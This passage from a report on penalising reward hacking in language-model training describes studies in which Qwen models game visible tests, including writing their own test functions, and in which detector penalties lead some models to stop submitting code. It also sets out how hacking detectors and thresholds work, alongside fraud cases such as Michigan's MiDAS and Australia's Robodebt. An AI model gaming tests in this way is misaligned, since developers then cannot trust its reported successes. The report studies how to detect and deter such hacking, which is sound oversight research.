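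Jiang and colleagues then continued ten pairs of runs to 360 steps. An "honest pass" is an honest solution that passes the visible tests.

| Step | Honest passes, HackTrace | Honest passes, self-report | No code, HackTrace | No code, self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 24.3% | 18.5% | 26% | 41% |
| 240 | 26.7% | 7.2% | 17% | 74% |
| 360 | 21.8% | 2.2% | 21% | 90% |

By the end, the models trained with the self-report probe had almost stopped submitting code. None of them cheated at step 360, so a developer looking only at the cheating rate would have thought the penalty had worked. Even with HackTrace, about a fifth of attempts contained no code, whereas models trained without a penalty always submitted some at step 120.

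Retraining the self-report probe on more complete labels largely solved the problem. The original labels had marked many failed shortcuts as honest work. Honest passes averaged 26.2% between steps 260 and 360 with the retrained probe, compared with 6.2% with the original. Penalising only the part of the score above 0.5 also helped, raising the average to 17.1%, though 5.2% of passing solutions were then cheats.

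A large penalty on honest work doesn't always cause this collapse. In runs with a much weaker KL penalty (the pull towards the starting model), the penalty on honest solutions averaged about 2.0, yet honest passes still averaged 23.6% between steps 140 and 240. Individual runs varied widely, and one of the ten models trained with HackTrace had almost completely stopped submitting code by step 240.

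A simple detector was also enough. A classifier based on 22 features of the submitted files kept honest passes at 33.3% over those steps, compared with 24.5% for the latest version of HackTrace. In both cases, about 1% or less of passing solutions involved cheating.

### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the detectors' training data. The successful probe from 2025 was trained on examples of the loophole, while the deception probe that failed in 2026 was not. When Wong and colleagues trained a new probe on attempts from three hacking runs, it was highly effective at suppressing hacking on the coding task. HackTrace was also trained on thousands of examples of the shortcuts it was meant to catch. These results show what a developer can achieve against a known hack, but are less informative about undiscovered loopholes, where the detector has to rely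 on a general concept of cheating.

The pattern of a detector's errors matters as well as their number. In the 2026 LeetCode study, simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real detectors that had been equally or more accurate before training. The simulated mistakes were random, so the model had nothing consistent to learn from them. Experiments that simulate wrongful penalties at random therefore probably underestimate the harm done by real ones. Egashira and colleagues want researchers to describe the patterns in a checker's errors along with the overall rates.

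Harder tasks increase the incentive to hack, as the deterrence inequality showed. They also make honest successes rarer, so wrongly penalising one matters more.

How much harm a penalty appears to do also depends on the baseline. In the biography experiment, 11% of claims were correct when the model trained with the loophole and no detector. The improved judge raised this to 32%, but models trained without the loophole reached 49%. Accuracy with the judge was therefore 21 percentage points above the first baseline and 17 below the second. Some of the 17-point gap may come from wrongful penalties, and some from the reward still favouring detail over accuracy.

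Jiang and colleagues compare their penalties with training in which cheating had largely replaced honest work, so almost any effective penalty would look good. The gain from 3–6% to 16–17% shows that stopping the cheating helped far more than the wrongful penalties hurt over 120 steps. The comparison doesn't measure how many problems the model would have solved if there had been nothing to exploit.

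If a model wouldn't hack without a detector, adding one can only do harm. In four of the ten LeetCode runs on the easiest puzzles, the model never learned to hack, even without a detector. All or nearly all penalties in such a run would punish honest behaviour. A developer can't know in advance which runs these will be, but can do a few runs without penalties to estimate how much hacking would reduce learning.

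### How far the findings apply

All the models in these experiments are from Alibaba's Qwen family and have between 4 and 14 billion parameters. The researchers also trained only a small set of added parameters, which takes less compute than updating the whole model. Larger models might find more varied hacks, or more honest ways to avoid a false positive.

Other model families may behave differently too. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, Qwen models learned to hack very slowly unless explicitly asked to look for hacks. OpenAI's gpt-oss models more readily applied what they had learned about hacking to new coding problems. EleutherAI used about 750 problems and 26 kinds of exploit, a much wider range than in the experiments with penalties.

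The hacking was partly artificial. Jiang and colleagues' instructions allowed shortcuts, but with neutral instructions the model took them in only 0.9% of attempts. Khalifa and colleagues' model had seen hacks in its worked examples. Wong and colleagues let hacking emerge without encouragement, but each task had a single loophole that the researchers already knew about.

Because the researchers knew the loophole, they could label hacks reliably, especially in code. The labels for the other tasks were less certain. In small samples, people agreed with the automated medical grader on 96% of answers and with the biography fact-checker on 88.5% of claims. Work that takes hours and involves many files would be harder to label, so researchers would have trouble telling a detector's mistakes from their own labelling errors.

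The tasks also contained few of the honest actions that are hardest for detectors to judge. A LeetCode puzzle gives the model no good reason to write its own run_tests(). Jiang and colleagues included some problems with incorrect tests, but the model couldn't edit the tests during this training, so an honest attempt could not pass. None of these experiments measured whether penalties make a model less likely to repair a broken test when it should.

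## What fraud detection shows about the cost of false accusations

The experiments with reward-hacking penalties ran for only a few hundred training steps, too few to show all the effects wrongful penalties might have. Insurers, banks and benefit agencies have run fraud detectors on millions of people for years. In Michigan and Australia, courts and official reviews examined the accusations and what happened to the people accused.

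Fraud detection software usually scores each claim or payment using warning signs. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software triggers an action such as an investigation, a block or an automatic penalty.

The harm from false accusations depends as much on what happens to flagged claims as on how claims are scored. Dionne, Giuliano and Picard (2009), in *Optimal Auditing with Scoring*, calculated the best detection policy for a large European car insurer with about 500,000 claims. The policy wrongly flags about 4% of honest claims, or roughly 19,500. Investigating each one costs €280, so the insurer spends about €5.4 million on these mistakes, and the honest customers still get their money. If the insurer refused every flagged claim instead, the false-positive rate would be the same, but honest customers would lose about €25 million, because the average claim is €1,284. If it also fined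 them four times the value of the claim, as Michigan did in some benefit cases, they would lose another €100 million.

### Investigations that lose money

The insurer's score uses 13 warning signs, such as falsified documents, a change to the original claim or pressure for a quick settlement. Each sign is either present or absent, so there are 8,192 possible combinations. Dionne and colleagues ranked the combinations by how much more common each is among fraudulent claims than among honest ones. They proved that the best policy is to investigate every claim whose combination ranks above a certain point, and no others.

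To find that point, the model has to include people's reactions. People differ in how much dishonesty bothers them, which the paper calls the moral cost of fraud. Someone who hasn't had an accident files a false claim if this cost is below a cutoff, and the cutoff falls as the chance of an investigation rises. An investigation can therefore save money both by catching a false claim and by discouraging other people from filing them.

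If investigations deter no fraud, one pays for itself only when the chance of fraud is above about 22%, which is the €280 cost of an investigation divided by the €1,284 saved when a claim is fraudulent. Investigating 1,000 claims that each have a 15% chance of being fraudulent would cost €280,000 and save €192,600, a loss of €87,400. The insurer still saves money overall if the policy deters 69 fraudulent claims that the insurer would otherwise have paid, which is less than 0.2% of the 40,000 fraudulent claims in the portfolio.

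Such a policy is hard to stick to. By the time the insurer decides whether to investigate, the customer has already filed the claim, so skipping a loss-making investigation saves money. If the insurer often does this, customers find out and the deterrence disappears. Dionne and colleagues therefore argue that an insurer has to commit to the policy and shouldn't run its investigation unit as a profit centre. Paying investigators a fixed bonus for each fraud they catch causes a similar problem, because they would neglect groups of customers in which fraud is rarer.

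Investigating every claim would cost €61.60 per policyholder, nearly three times the €22.60 that fraud costs if the insurer investigates nothing. The best investigation strategy lowers the total cost to €13.21 per policyholder. Under this strategy, the insurer investigates 67% of fraudulent claims and finds fraud in 58% of its investigations. Across the portfolio, it saves about €21 million, or 41% of the cost of fraud.

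These estimates leave deterrence out. Dionne and colleagues show that the insurer should investigate more if fraud responds strongly to the risk of getting caught, but they could not directly observe that response. Their data therefore support the reasoning behind loss-making investigations but don't show how many are worthwhile. They also counted suspected fraud as fraud, so some of the "fraudulent" claims may have been honest.

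The model also assumes that a false positive costs only the €280 investigation. If each mistaken investigation drove away about €1,100 of future business, the €21 million saving would disappear.

A detector in AI training can likewise be worth running even when it finds few hacks. Committing to a checking policy is easier in training than in insurance, because the software applies the same rule every time. But an insurer pays an honest claim after investigating it, while a training system usually takes the reward away as soon as the detector flags an attempt. The insurance result supports checking many honest attempts, which does much less harm than penalising them.

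### Declined card payments

A bank has little time to investigate a card payment, so its software approves or declines the payment immediately. A false decline occurs when the software rejects a cardholder's legitimate payment.

A bank can lose a customer by mistakenly declining a single legitimate purchase. *Combating False Declines Through Customer Engagement* (2017), by the financial research firm Aite Group, reports a survey of 1,095 US consumers in which people with higher incomes were more likely than people with lower incomes to leave their bank after a false decline. A survey is weaker evidence than records of closed accounts, but if the pattern is right, false declines tend to drive away customers who probably bring the bank more business than average.

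False declines are also harder to count than missed fraud. Cardholders will probably report a stranger's purchase on their statement, but if their own purchase is declined, they may pay with another card, and then the bank never learns that the payment was honest. A bank that relies on complaints will therefore underestimate its false declines. AI developers can avoid this problem by examining a sample of flagged attempts.

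### Michigan's MiDAS system

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) went a step further than a block and imposed penalties. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency used it to find people who had claimed benefits fraudulently, often with no human involvement. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by Fast Enterprises LLC* describes how it worked:

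1. MiDAS looked for discrepancies between a person's benefit claims and employers' records.
2. When it found one, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic messages had 10 days to reply, and people who received letters had 14.
3. If nobody replied in time, MiDAS recorded that the claimant had deliberately misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant also indicated that any false information was unintentional.
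4. It demanded the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount.
5. If the claimant neither appealed within 30 days nor paid, the state seized tax refunds and then part of the person's wages.

The burden of proof was therefore on the claimant, who might not have known about the accusation. The questionnaire included no warning that silence would count as fraud, and MiDAS couldn't assess intent. A consulting firm had advised the agency to explain its allegations more clearly and have an examiner review the software's decisions. The firm had also advised it to offer fewer answers that led to a finding of no fraud, and to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought the penalties were too harsh.

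One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, received benefits in the first half of 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, ten months after the payments ended, and she didn't respond. A year later MiDAS sent her a demand to repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380. Cahoo admitted deleting the agency's emails because she no longer claimed benefits, which was careless but doesn't show that she committed fraud.

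The agency sent another claimant, Kristen Mendyk, her questionnaire at her old address after she had moved. The state took $5,984 from her tax refunds and wages. She acknowledged reporting the wrong earnings but said it was a mistake, and later signed a court settlement admitting fraud. Her case shows that an unfair procedure can also affect people who did break the rules.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. It published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

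| How the agency had decided the case | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer only | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Overall, about 70% of the findings were wrong, a precision of about 30%. The higher figure of 93% in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) came from an earlier review of only some of the cases. None of these figures is a false-positive rate, because the reviews didn't count the honest claimants MiDAS didn't flag.

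In most of the reversed cases, MiDAS had correctly identified an overpayment, but the person hadn't intended to commit fraud.

Investigators made the findings more reliable, but nearly half were still wrong. One likely reason is that staff could decide cases by the computer's own rules, which would have repeated many of its errors. The cases that went to investigators may also have differed from the others.

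Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes a partial review of the cases with staff involvement. In 72% of the reversals, the agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter. If someone worked for six weeks, lost the job and claimed benefits for the next seven, averaging made it look as if they had earned wages while claiming. After the US Department of Labor disallowed the practice, the agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Some reversals therefore reflect missing evidence and don't prove that the claimant was honest.

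The agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, and Michigan later banned findings based only on discrepancies a computer had identified. By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than $20.8 million. A separate class action led to a $20 million settlement, which a state court gave final approval in January 2024, according to the Michigan Department of Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024).

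Few of the people accused could share in that settlement. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) reports that the agency attributes about 40,000 false accusations to the computer system. The settlement covered only people who had to pay, or lost tax refunds, without a chance to defend themselves. The claimants' lawyers, Pitt McGehee Palmer Bonanni & Rivers, put the number of people covered at just over 3,000 in *Bauserman Class Action Settlement Granted Final Approval*. In July 2024, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency warned 377 people in *Claimants in Bauserman case against UIA must return signed release* (2024) that they could lose their payment if they didn't return a form.

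A separate claim against the agency's supervisors failed because the claimants hadn't shown that the procedures violated any clearly established law, according to Justia's summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

### Australia's Robodebt scheme

Australia's government made the averaging error on a larger scale. From about July 2015 to November 2019, its Robodebt scheme divided a person's income from tax records evenly across the fortnights of a period and compared the result with the income the person had reported while receiving benefits.

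Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, then stops working and receives benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights. The student correctly reports no income during that time. Averaging spreads the earnings over all 26 fortnights at A$500 each, so the student appears to have hidden A$6,500.

This was common. In an analysis for the royal commission that investigated the scheme, Professor Whiteford of the Australian National University found that almost nobody who earned money had completely stable earnings. Many people had also received benefits for only part of the year, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. In Austaxpolicy, Whiteford notes that averaging worked particularly badly for students because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

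If a recipient's tax records didn't match their reported income, they had to explain why or face a debt. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes people trying to obtain payslips and bank statements from years earlier. The government department could have ordered employers and banks to produce those documents, but it left the people it accused to find them.

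The scheme also expanded into cases where overpayments were less likely. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 files with income discrepancies for each year. Those files had probably yielded most of the overpayments, according to extracts from the royal commission's report that the advocacy group Self-Employed Australia published. Overpayments would have been rarer in the remaining files, so a larger share of accusations would have been wrong even with a sound method. According to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*, the government sent 20,000 debt notices a week at the scheme's peak in 2017, about the number of files staff had reviewed for a whole year.

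According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. It has admitted that debts based only on averaging had no proper legal basis.

That isn't an error rate like Michigan's, because some people still owed money after the government recalculated their debts properly. The settlement has a separate category for those who owed at least as much as the government had collected. A method with no legal basis can still sometimes reach the right answer, just as a detector can flag a real hack for a bad reason.

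The government's own lawyers raised concerns about averaging in 2014, before the scheme began, and a tribunal repeatedly rejected averaging as proof of a debt. Internal legal advice assumed that anyone with an averaged debt must have failed to report a change in income, which the royal commission called "an extraordinary assumption".

The harm went far beyond money. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that some people went without food and others took their own lives. The Federal Court noted many documented deaths connected to the debts. The Robodebt royal commission wrote that people "were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money" (quoted in Prime Minister of Australia, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*).

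The government refunded or cancelled the debts and paid a further A$112 million under a 2021 settlement. After the royal commission uncovered documents about what officials had known, claimants appealed for more. In June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$13.5 million for legal costs and A$60 million to run the payment scheme. About 125,000 people have registered. They can choose a quick fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or apply for an individual assessment if their losses were larger. As of October 2026, Services Australia expected fixed payments to be made by March 2027 and individual ones to start in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended (*New robodebt class action settlement*).

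The government had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through income matching. According to the Greens, the royal commission estimated a net cost of A$565 million before the second settlement. The New Daily gives a total cost of more than A$2.4 billion. That total roughly equals the unlawful debts plus both settlements, so much of it appears to be money the government never had a right to.

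### Which of these costs occur in AI training

| Cost of a false accusation | Example from fraud detection | Counterpart in AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Direct loss | People pay debts they don't owe | Lost skill and wasted computing |
| Review work | An insurer investigates honest claims | Second checks and human reading of flagged attempts |
| Lost trust | Wrongly accused people stop trusting the agency | None in the model, but engineers may start to ignore the detector |
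| Withdrawal of honest users | Cardholders change banks | The model avoids a legitimate method or stops trying |
| Unequal burdens | Averaging penalises people with irregular earnings | Some kinds of honest work lose more reward than others |

False accusations in fraud detection and in AI training differ most in the direct loss they cause, because nothing in training corresponds to a seized wage, a bankruptcy or a death. The developer still pays for the computing used to generate each flagged attempt, which is as much as a rewarded attempt uses. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of honest attempts, about 5% of the computing spent on honest attempts is wasted, in addition to the harm from the penalties.

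Developers also pay for their own review work, while Michigan and Australia left much of that work to the people they accused. That should give developers a stronger reason to fix a bad detector. However, they may not notice the problem, because they get no warning from a penalised model. In Australia, claimants challenged their debts before a tribunal, which warned the government in its decisions that averaging was unsound.

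The parallel with fraud detection is weakest for lost trust, because wrongful penalties change a model's behaviour through its reward, and we need not assume that the model also resents them. But the people who run the detector can lose trust in it, as Axelsson feared, and might then dismiss an alarm about a real hack.

The models that almost stopped submitting code under Jiang and colleagues' self-report probe closely resemble customers who leave a bank. A bank can see which customers have closed their accounts and try to win them back, but a developer may not notice that a model has abandoned a method.

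Even a well-designed detector can put an unequal burden on honest people. In the insurer's data, about 10% of claims from certain drivers with only third-party insurance were fraudulent, compared with 5.8% in a comparison group. The cheapest investigation policy sets a stricter threshold for the first group. The published results imply that, under this policy, the insurer investigates about 5.4% of that group's honest claims but only 2.6% of the other's. An honest driver in the first group is about twice as likely to be investigated because other people in that group commit more fraud.

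A developer who uses a stricter threshold on tasks where hacking is common creates the same imbalance, by wrongly penalising honest work on those tasks more often. This isn't unfair to the model in the way it is to a driver, but it may harm the people who need that work done. If the tasks involve repairing tests, for example, the model may become worse at repairing them.

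## Choosing the threshold and the size of the penalty

A developer can set a detector's threshold to penalise any attempt that is likely enough to be a hack, or choose the threshold for its effect on the model's later behaviour. These two approaches can lead to very different thresholds, even with the same detector and error rates.

### Weighing each case

Suppose a detector's score implies that an attempt has a probability *q* of being a hack. If the developer penalises the attempt, the expected cost is (1 − *q*) × C(false), where C(false) is the cost of a wrongful penalty. If the developer leaves it alone, the expected cost is *q* × C(miss), where C(miss) is the cost of a missed hack. Penalising is cheaper when

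*q* > C(false) / (C(false) + C(miss))

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives a general version of this cost rule in which correct decisions can also have costs or benefits. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the cutoff is 50%. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the eighteenth century that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the cutoff for conviction is a probability of guilt of about 91%. In a survey cited in *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012), American federal judges put "beyond a reasonable doubt" at 90% on average.

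The cutoff can also be very low. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank that approves a card payment earns 2% of the amount if the payment is legitimate and loses the whole amount if it is fraudulent. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank $20 because it annoys the customer, while refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. With these values, the bank should refuse a $10 payment if the chance of fraud is above 40%, but a $1,000 payment if the chance is above 4%. Most of the large payments it refuses could therefore be legitimate.

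Elkan warns that people often measure such costs from different starting points and count the same loss twice. For example, if a developer counts the learning lost when an honest solution goes unrewarded as a cost of penalising it, they can't also count that learning as a benefit of not penalising it.

The probability *q*, like precision, falls as hacking becomes rarer. At a base rate of 2%, the developer needs evidence that is 49 times as likely to appear in a hack as in an honest attempt for *q* to reach even 50%.

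Koppl (2018), in *Comment on Laudan*, calculated the same effect for juries. Suppose a jury has to be 90% sure of guilt to convict. If it starts with even odds, the evidence has to be nine times as likely to come from a guilty person as from an innocent one. If it starts at a 10% probability of guilt, the evidence has to be 81 times as likely. If it starts above 90%, it can convict on evidence that points towards innocence. Koppl was objecting to a proposal to convict repeat offenders at a probability of about 70%, which would let a jury do this from a lower starting probability. The cost rule creates the same problem on a task where nearly every attempt is a hack, because even an attempt that looks fairly honest may be above the cutoff.

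### One detector at three settings

Suppose a developer can run a detector at a strict, medium or lenient setting. The table shows the results for 10,000 attempts when 2% or 50% of them are hacks.

| Setting | Catch rate | False-positive rate | *J* | Caught hacks at 2% | Wrongful penalties at 2% | Caught hacks at 50% | Wrongful penalties at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 95% | 20% | 0.75 | 190 | 1,960 | 4,750 | 1,000 |
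| Medium | 85% | 5% | 0.80 | 170 | 490 | 4,250 | 250 |
| Lenient | 60% | 1% | 0.59 | 120 | 98 | 3,000 | 50 |

At 2% hacking, moving from the medium to the strict threshold catches 20 more hacks and adds 1,470 wrongful penalties. By the cost rule, this is worthwhile only if a missed hack is about 74 times as harmful as a wrongful penalty. At 50% hacking, the same change catches 500 more hacks and adds 750 wrongful penalties, so a missed hack need only be 1.5 times as harmful.

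If a missed hack is five times as bad as a wrongful penalty, the cost rule leads to the lenient setting when the hacking rate is 2% and the strict one when it is 50%. A developer following it would therefore relax the detector as hacking became rarer.

A developer who cares only about deterrence would instead choose the medium setting. In the deterrence inequality, the incentive to work honestly depends on *J*, which is highest at that setting whatever the hacking rate. Moving to the strict setting would weaken deterrence by lowering *J* from 0.80 to 0.75, and would add 1,470 wrongful penalties.

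### Weighing incentives

Maximising *J* is the right rule if people choose only between a harmful act and a harmless alternative, and a court might punish either. Kaplow (2011), in *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, derived this result but argued that it leaves out an important effect of wrongful penalties, which also make people give up useful activities they would never have exchanged for a harmful one. Doctors may avoid high-risk patients for fear of malpractice suits, and companies may avoid aggressive but legal price cuts.

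Kaplow's second model therefore has two kinds of opportunity, one to do something harmful and one to do something useful. In both cases, the alternative is to do nothing. Lowering the amount of evidence that a court requires raises the expected penalty for both acts. At the best threshold, the gain from deterrence equals the loss from chilling:

extra expected penalty on harmful acts × harmful acts at the margin × (harm − private gain)

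= extra expected penalty on useful acts × useful acts at the margin × private benefit

Acts at the margin are those that a slightly higher expected penalty would prevent. If few useful acts are at the margin, a stricter threshold deters little useful activity, even if it produces many wrongful penalties.

This condition doesn't include a probability of guilt, and Kaplow concludes that the best threshold could correspond to any probability. If an act is extremely harmful and few useful acts resemble it, courts should punish on weak evidence. If the harm is slight and the threat of punishment would stop a lot of useful activity, the best rule may be close to immunity.

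Kaplow also objects that the cost rule treats the cost of a false positive as a constant. That cost depends on how many people change their behaviour, which depends on the threshold.

Suppose the penalty equals the reward for passing a task's tests, and the model can always fall back on a plain method that the detector never flags. At the strict setting, wrongful penalties lower the average reward of a more inventive method by 0.20, so the model will abandon that method unless it solves at least 20 percentage points more tasks than the plain one. The required advantage is five points at the medium setting and one point at the lenient setting. Moving from medium to strict eliminates most inventive methods if their advantage is usually about ten points, but few if it is usually 30, even though the move adds just as many wrongful penalties in both cases.

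A model in training can hack, work honestly or give up. Kaplow leaves out such three-way choices but expects that including them wouldn't change the results qualitatively. They do, however, affect which setting deters most. If the detector checks every attempt, the medium setting does. If it checks only attempts that pass the tests, the earlier formula *t* − *sf* replaces *J*, and the strict setting deters more than the medium one whenever the solve rate is below two thirds. On a task the model never solves, deterrence depends only on the catch rate.

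The cost rule is still right for some decisions. Kaplow compares it to choosing a medical treatment, where the doctor's threshold doesn't affect whether the patient is ill. A vaccine may be worthwhile for someone with less than a one in 1,000 chance of catching a disease, while a dangerous treatment may be a bad idea even for someone who has a 90% chance of dying without it. Similarly, when a developer uses a detector to decide whether to send finished code to a customer, the threshold doesn't affect what the code does. In training, the penalty is meant to change later attempts, so its effect on them should determine the threshold.

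Kaplow admits that the effects on behaviour are hard to measure in a legal system. Developers can measure them more easily by training copies of the same model at two thresholds and comparing how often each copy hacks, which methods it uses and how many tasks it solves.

### How a required probability of guilt undoes deterrence

Suppose a developer uses the medium setting and penalises flagged attempts only when at least half of them are hacks. When hacking falls to 2% of attempts, only 26% of flagged attempts are hacks, so the developer suspends the penalties. Hacking then earns more reward again and spreads. Once it passes 5.6% of attempts, more than half of flagged attempts are hacks and the penalties return. Under this rule, the developer can't keep hacking below 5.6% because the penalties stop whenever it falls that low.

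The next table shows the hacking rate at which each setting reaches a required share of correct flags.

| Setting | Half of flags correct | 90% of flags correct |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 17% | 65% |
| Medium | 5.6% | 35% |
| Lenient | 1.6% | 13% |

Friedman and Wickelgren (2006), in *Bayesian Juries and The Limits to Deterrence*, found a similar floor in a model of criminal trials. Jurors in the model take into account how common crime is. When crime is very rare, imperfect evidence can't convince them, so some crime always remains. Better evidence lowers this floor, as does a rule that prosecutors may bring only stronger cases to trial, but heavier punishment doesn't, even with no limit on its size. In the table, likewise, flags based on stronger evidence remain convincing at lower hacking rates.

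*Doping, the Inspection Game, and Bayesian Monitoring* (Kirstein, 2009) begins with a perfect test that costs money. An anti-doping official who expects every athlete to be clean has no reason to pay for tests, but if nobody tests, athletes will dope. In the only stable outcome, the official tests unpredictably and athletes dope unpredictably. If doping causes harm worth 100 that a test would reverse, and a test costs 5, then 5% of athletes dope. Doubling the punishment halves the number of tests and leaves the doping rate at 5%.

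Kirstein then makes the test free but unreliable. The official gains *G* from punishing a doper and loses *L* from punishing a clean athlete, so punishment is worthwhile only if the probability of doping is at least *L* / (*L* + *G*). This has the same form as the cost rule. The model has three possible equilibria, meaning outcomes in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour alone:

- In the tyrannic one, the official punishes everyone whatever the test result, so every athlete dopes.
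- In the draconian one, the official punishes everyone who tests positive and some who test negative.
- In the lenient one, the official never punishes a negative result and punishes only some of the positive ones.

Athletes comply most in the lenient equilibrium. With the medium setting's error rates and *L* equal to *G*, about 5.6% of athletes dope in the lenient equilibrium and 86% in the draconian one. Few athletes stay clean in the draconian equilibrium because doing so offers so little protection. In the published version, *Doping, the Inspection Game, and Bayesian Enforcement* (2014), Kirstein recommends legal rules that prevent the tyrannic and draconian equilibria.

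Doping persists even in the lenient equilibrium, because an official who believed all athletes were clean would dismiss every positive test as a mistake. Heavier punishment again makes no difference, because the official responds by punishing fewer positive tests.

These results all depend on officials and jurors who decide case by case. An automated penalty avoids the problem because the software keeps applying it even when hacking is rare. But a developer can easily bring the problem back by writing a prompt that tells the judge that only 2% of attempts are hacks and to flag an attempt when hacking is more likely than not. The judge will then decide as Friedman and Wickelgren's jurors do. Recalibrating the detector to the current hacking rate while keeping a 50% cutoff has the same effect, as does having people approve each penalty only when they think the attempt is probably a hack.

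Developers can avoid this by choosing the threshold on a fixed set of labelled hacks and honest attempts, and keeping that threshold when hacking becomes rare. At 2% hacking, the medium setting would then still wrongly penalise about 490 of every 10,000 attempts. Those penalties are worth accepting only if the threat of a penalty is keeping hacking rare.

### Rare but severe penalties

The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that governments could save money by catching fewer offenders and punishing them more heavily. A 1% chance of a €10,000 fine has the same expected cost to an offender as a 10% chance of a €1,000 fine, but enforcing it takes far fewer inspectors. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, credit Becker's article with reviving a subject economists had mostly neglected since Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century.

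Becker's argument, at least in its simplest form, still holds when some penalties are wrongful. Kaplow explains that halving the number of people who go to court and doubling the fine leaves the expected fine unchanged for both the guilty and the innocent.

There are reasons not to push this very far with people. Fines can't exceed what a person owns, and many people dislike a small risk of a ruinous fine more than a larger risk of a modest one. Offenders may also respond more to the chance of punishment than to its size, as they did in Baumann and Friehe's experiment.

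An AI developer sets the penalty as part of the reward, so the agent's wealth doesn't limit the penalty's size. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) shows that, without that limit, rare checks with large penalties can deter misconduct if the evidence survives attempts to hide it and the agent can't learn in advance when a check will happen.

A developer can make penalties rarer by checking fewer attempts or by requiring stronger evidence, but only stronger evidence reduces the average loss to honest attempts. The table shows the smallest penalty that deters hacking, as a multiple of what the model would gain from hacking without a detector, and the average amount that honest attempts then lose.

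| Policy | Penalty needed | Average loss per honest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Strict setting, every attempt checked | 1.33 | 0.27 |
| Medium setting, every attempt checked | 1.25 | 0.06 |
| Medium setting, one attempt in ten checked | 12.5 | 0.06 |
| Lenient setting, every attempt checked | 1.69 | 0.02 |

Checking one attempt in ten saves computing but doesn't reduce the average penalty on honest work, because wrongful penalties become ten times rarer but ten times larger. The lenient setting requires a penalty about a third larger than the medium setting does, but honest attempts lose only about a quarter as much. Kaplow proved the general result that if a legal system raises the penalty and the amount of evidence it requires together, keeping deterrence constant, it discourages useful activity less, at no extra cost.

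This makes a lenient threshold with a heavier penalty look attractive, but standard GRPO limits how heavy a penalty can be. It divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so the advantage of one attempt in a group of eight always lies between −2.65 and +2.65.

Suppose seven attempts at a hard puzzle fail honestly and the eighth is a hack. The hack gets an advantage of +2.65 if the detector misses it, and −2.65 if the detector catches it and the penalty pushes its reward below that of the honest failures. If we ignore wrongful flags, these updates balance when the detector catches half of such hacks. At a lower catch rate, training reinforces hacking on that puzzle however large the penalty is. Checking one attempt in ten would therefore fail badly on tasks the model can't solve, and the lenient setting, which catches 60% of hacks, would barely work.

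An extreme penalty also distorts the advantages of the other attempts in the group. In the earlier group of eight honest attempts, three were correct, and one of those three was wrongly flagged. The standard penalty gives the flagged solution the same advantage as the five failures, −0.58. A penalty ten times as large gives it −2.62, the two other correct solutions +0.60 and the failures +0.28. The update then makes the failed attempts more likely, only because their rewards were higher than the penalised solution's.

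Dropping the division by the standard deviation removes the limit, but then a single wrongful penalty can dominate an update. So Becker's argument is much weaker for this kind of training than it first appears. A moderately heavier penalty can make up for a slightly more lenient threshold, but even an enormous one can't make up for a detector that catches few hacks.

### When punishment itself is costly

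Courts demand much stronger evidence than they would if they only wanted to maximise deterrence. *Better that ten guilty persons escape* (Rizzolli and Saraceno, 2011) showed that the cost of punishment is enough to explain this, even if convicting an innocent person and letting a guilty one go are equally bad morally. Many economists instead explain it by assuming that convicting an innocent person is worse.

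In their model, society loses from crime and from every punishment, whether the person is guilty or innocent. If a court using the standard of evidence that maximises *J* starts to require slightly more evidence, *J* barely changes, so deterrence stays almost the same. But the court punishes fewer guilty people and fewer innocent ones, which reduces the loss from punishment. The best standard therefore always requires more evidence than the one that maximises deterrence.

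The same reasoning applies to the detector. Suppose it has a setting slightly more lenient than medium, with a catch rate of 82% and a false-positive rate of 3%. *J* falls only from 0.80 to 0.79, but at a 2% hacking rate, wrongful penalties fall from 490 to 294. In training, almost all the harm penalties do comes from wrongful ones, because penalising a hack removes no behaviour the developer wants to keep.

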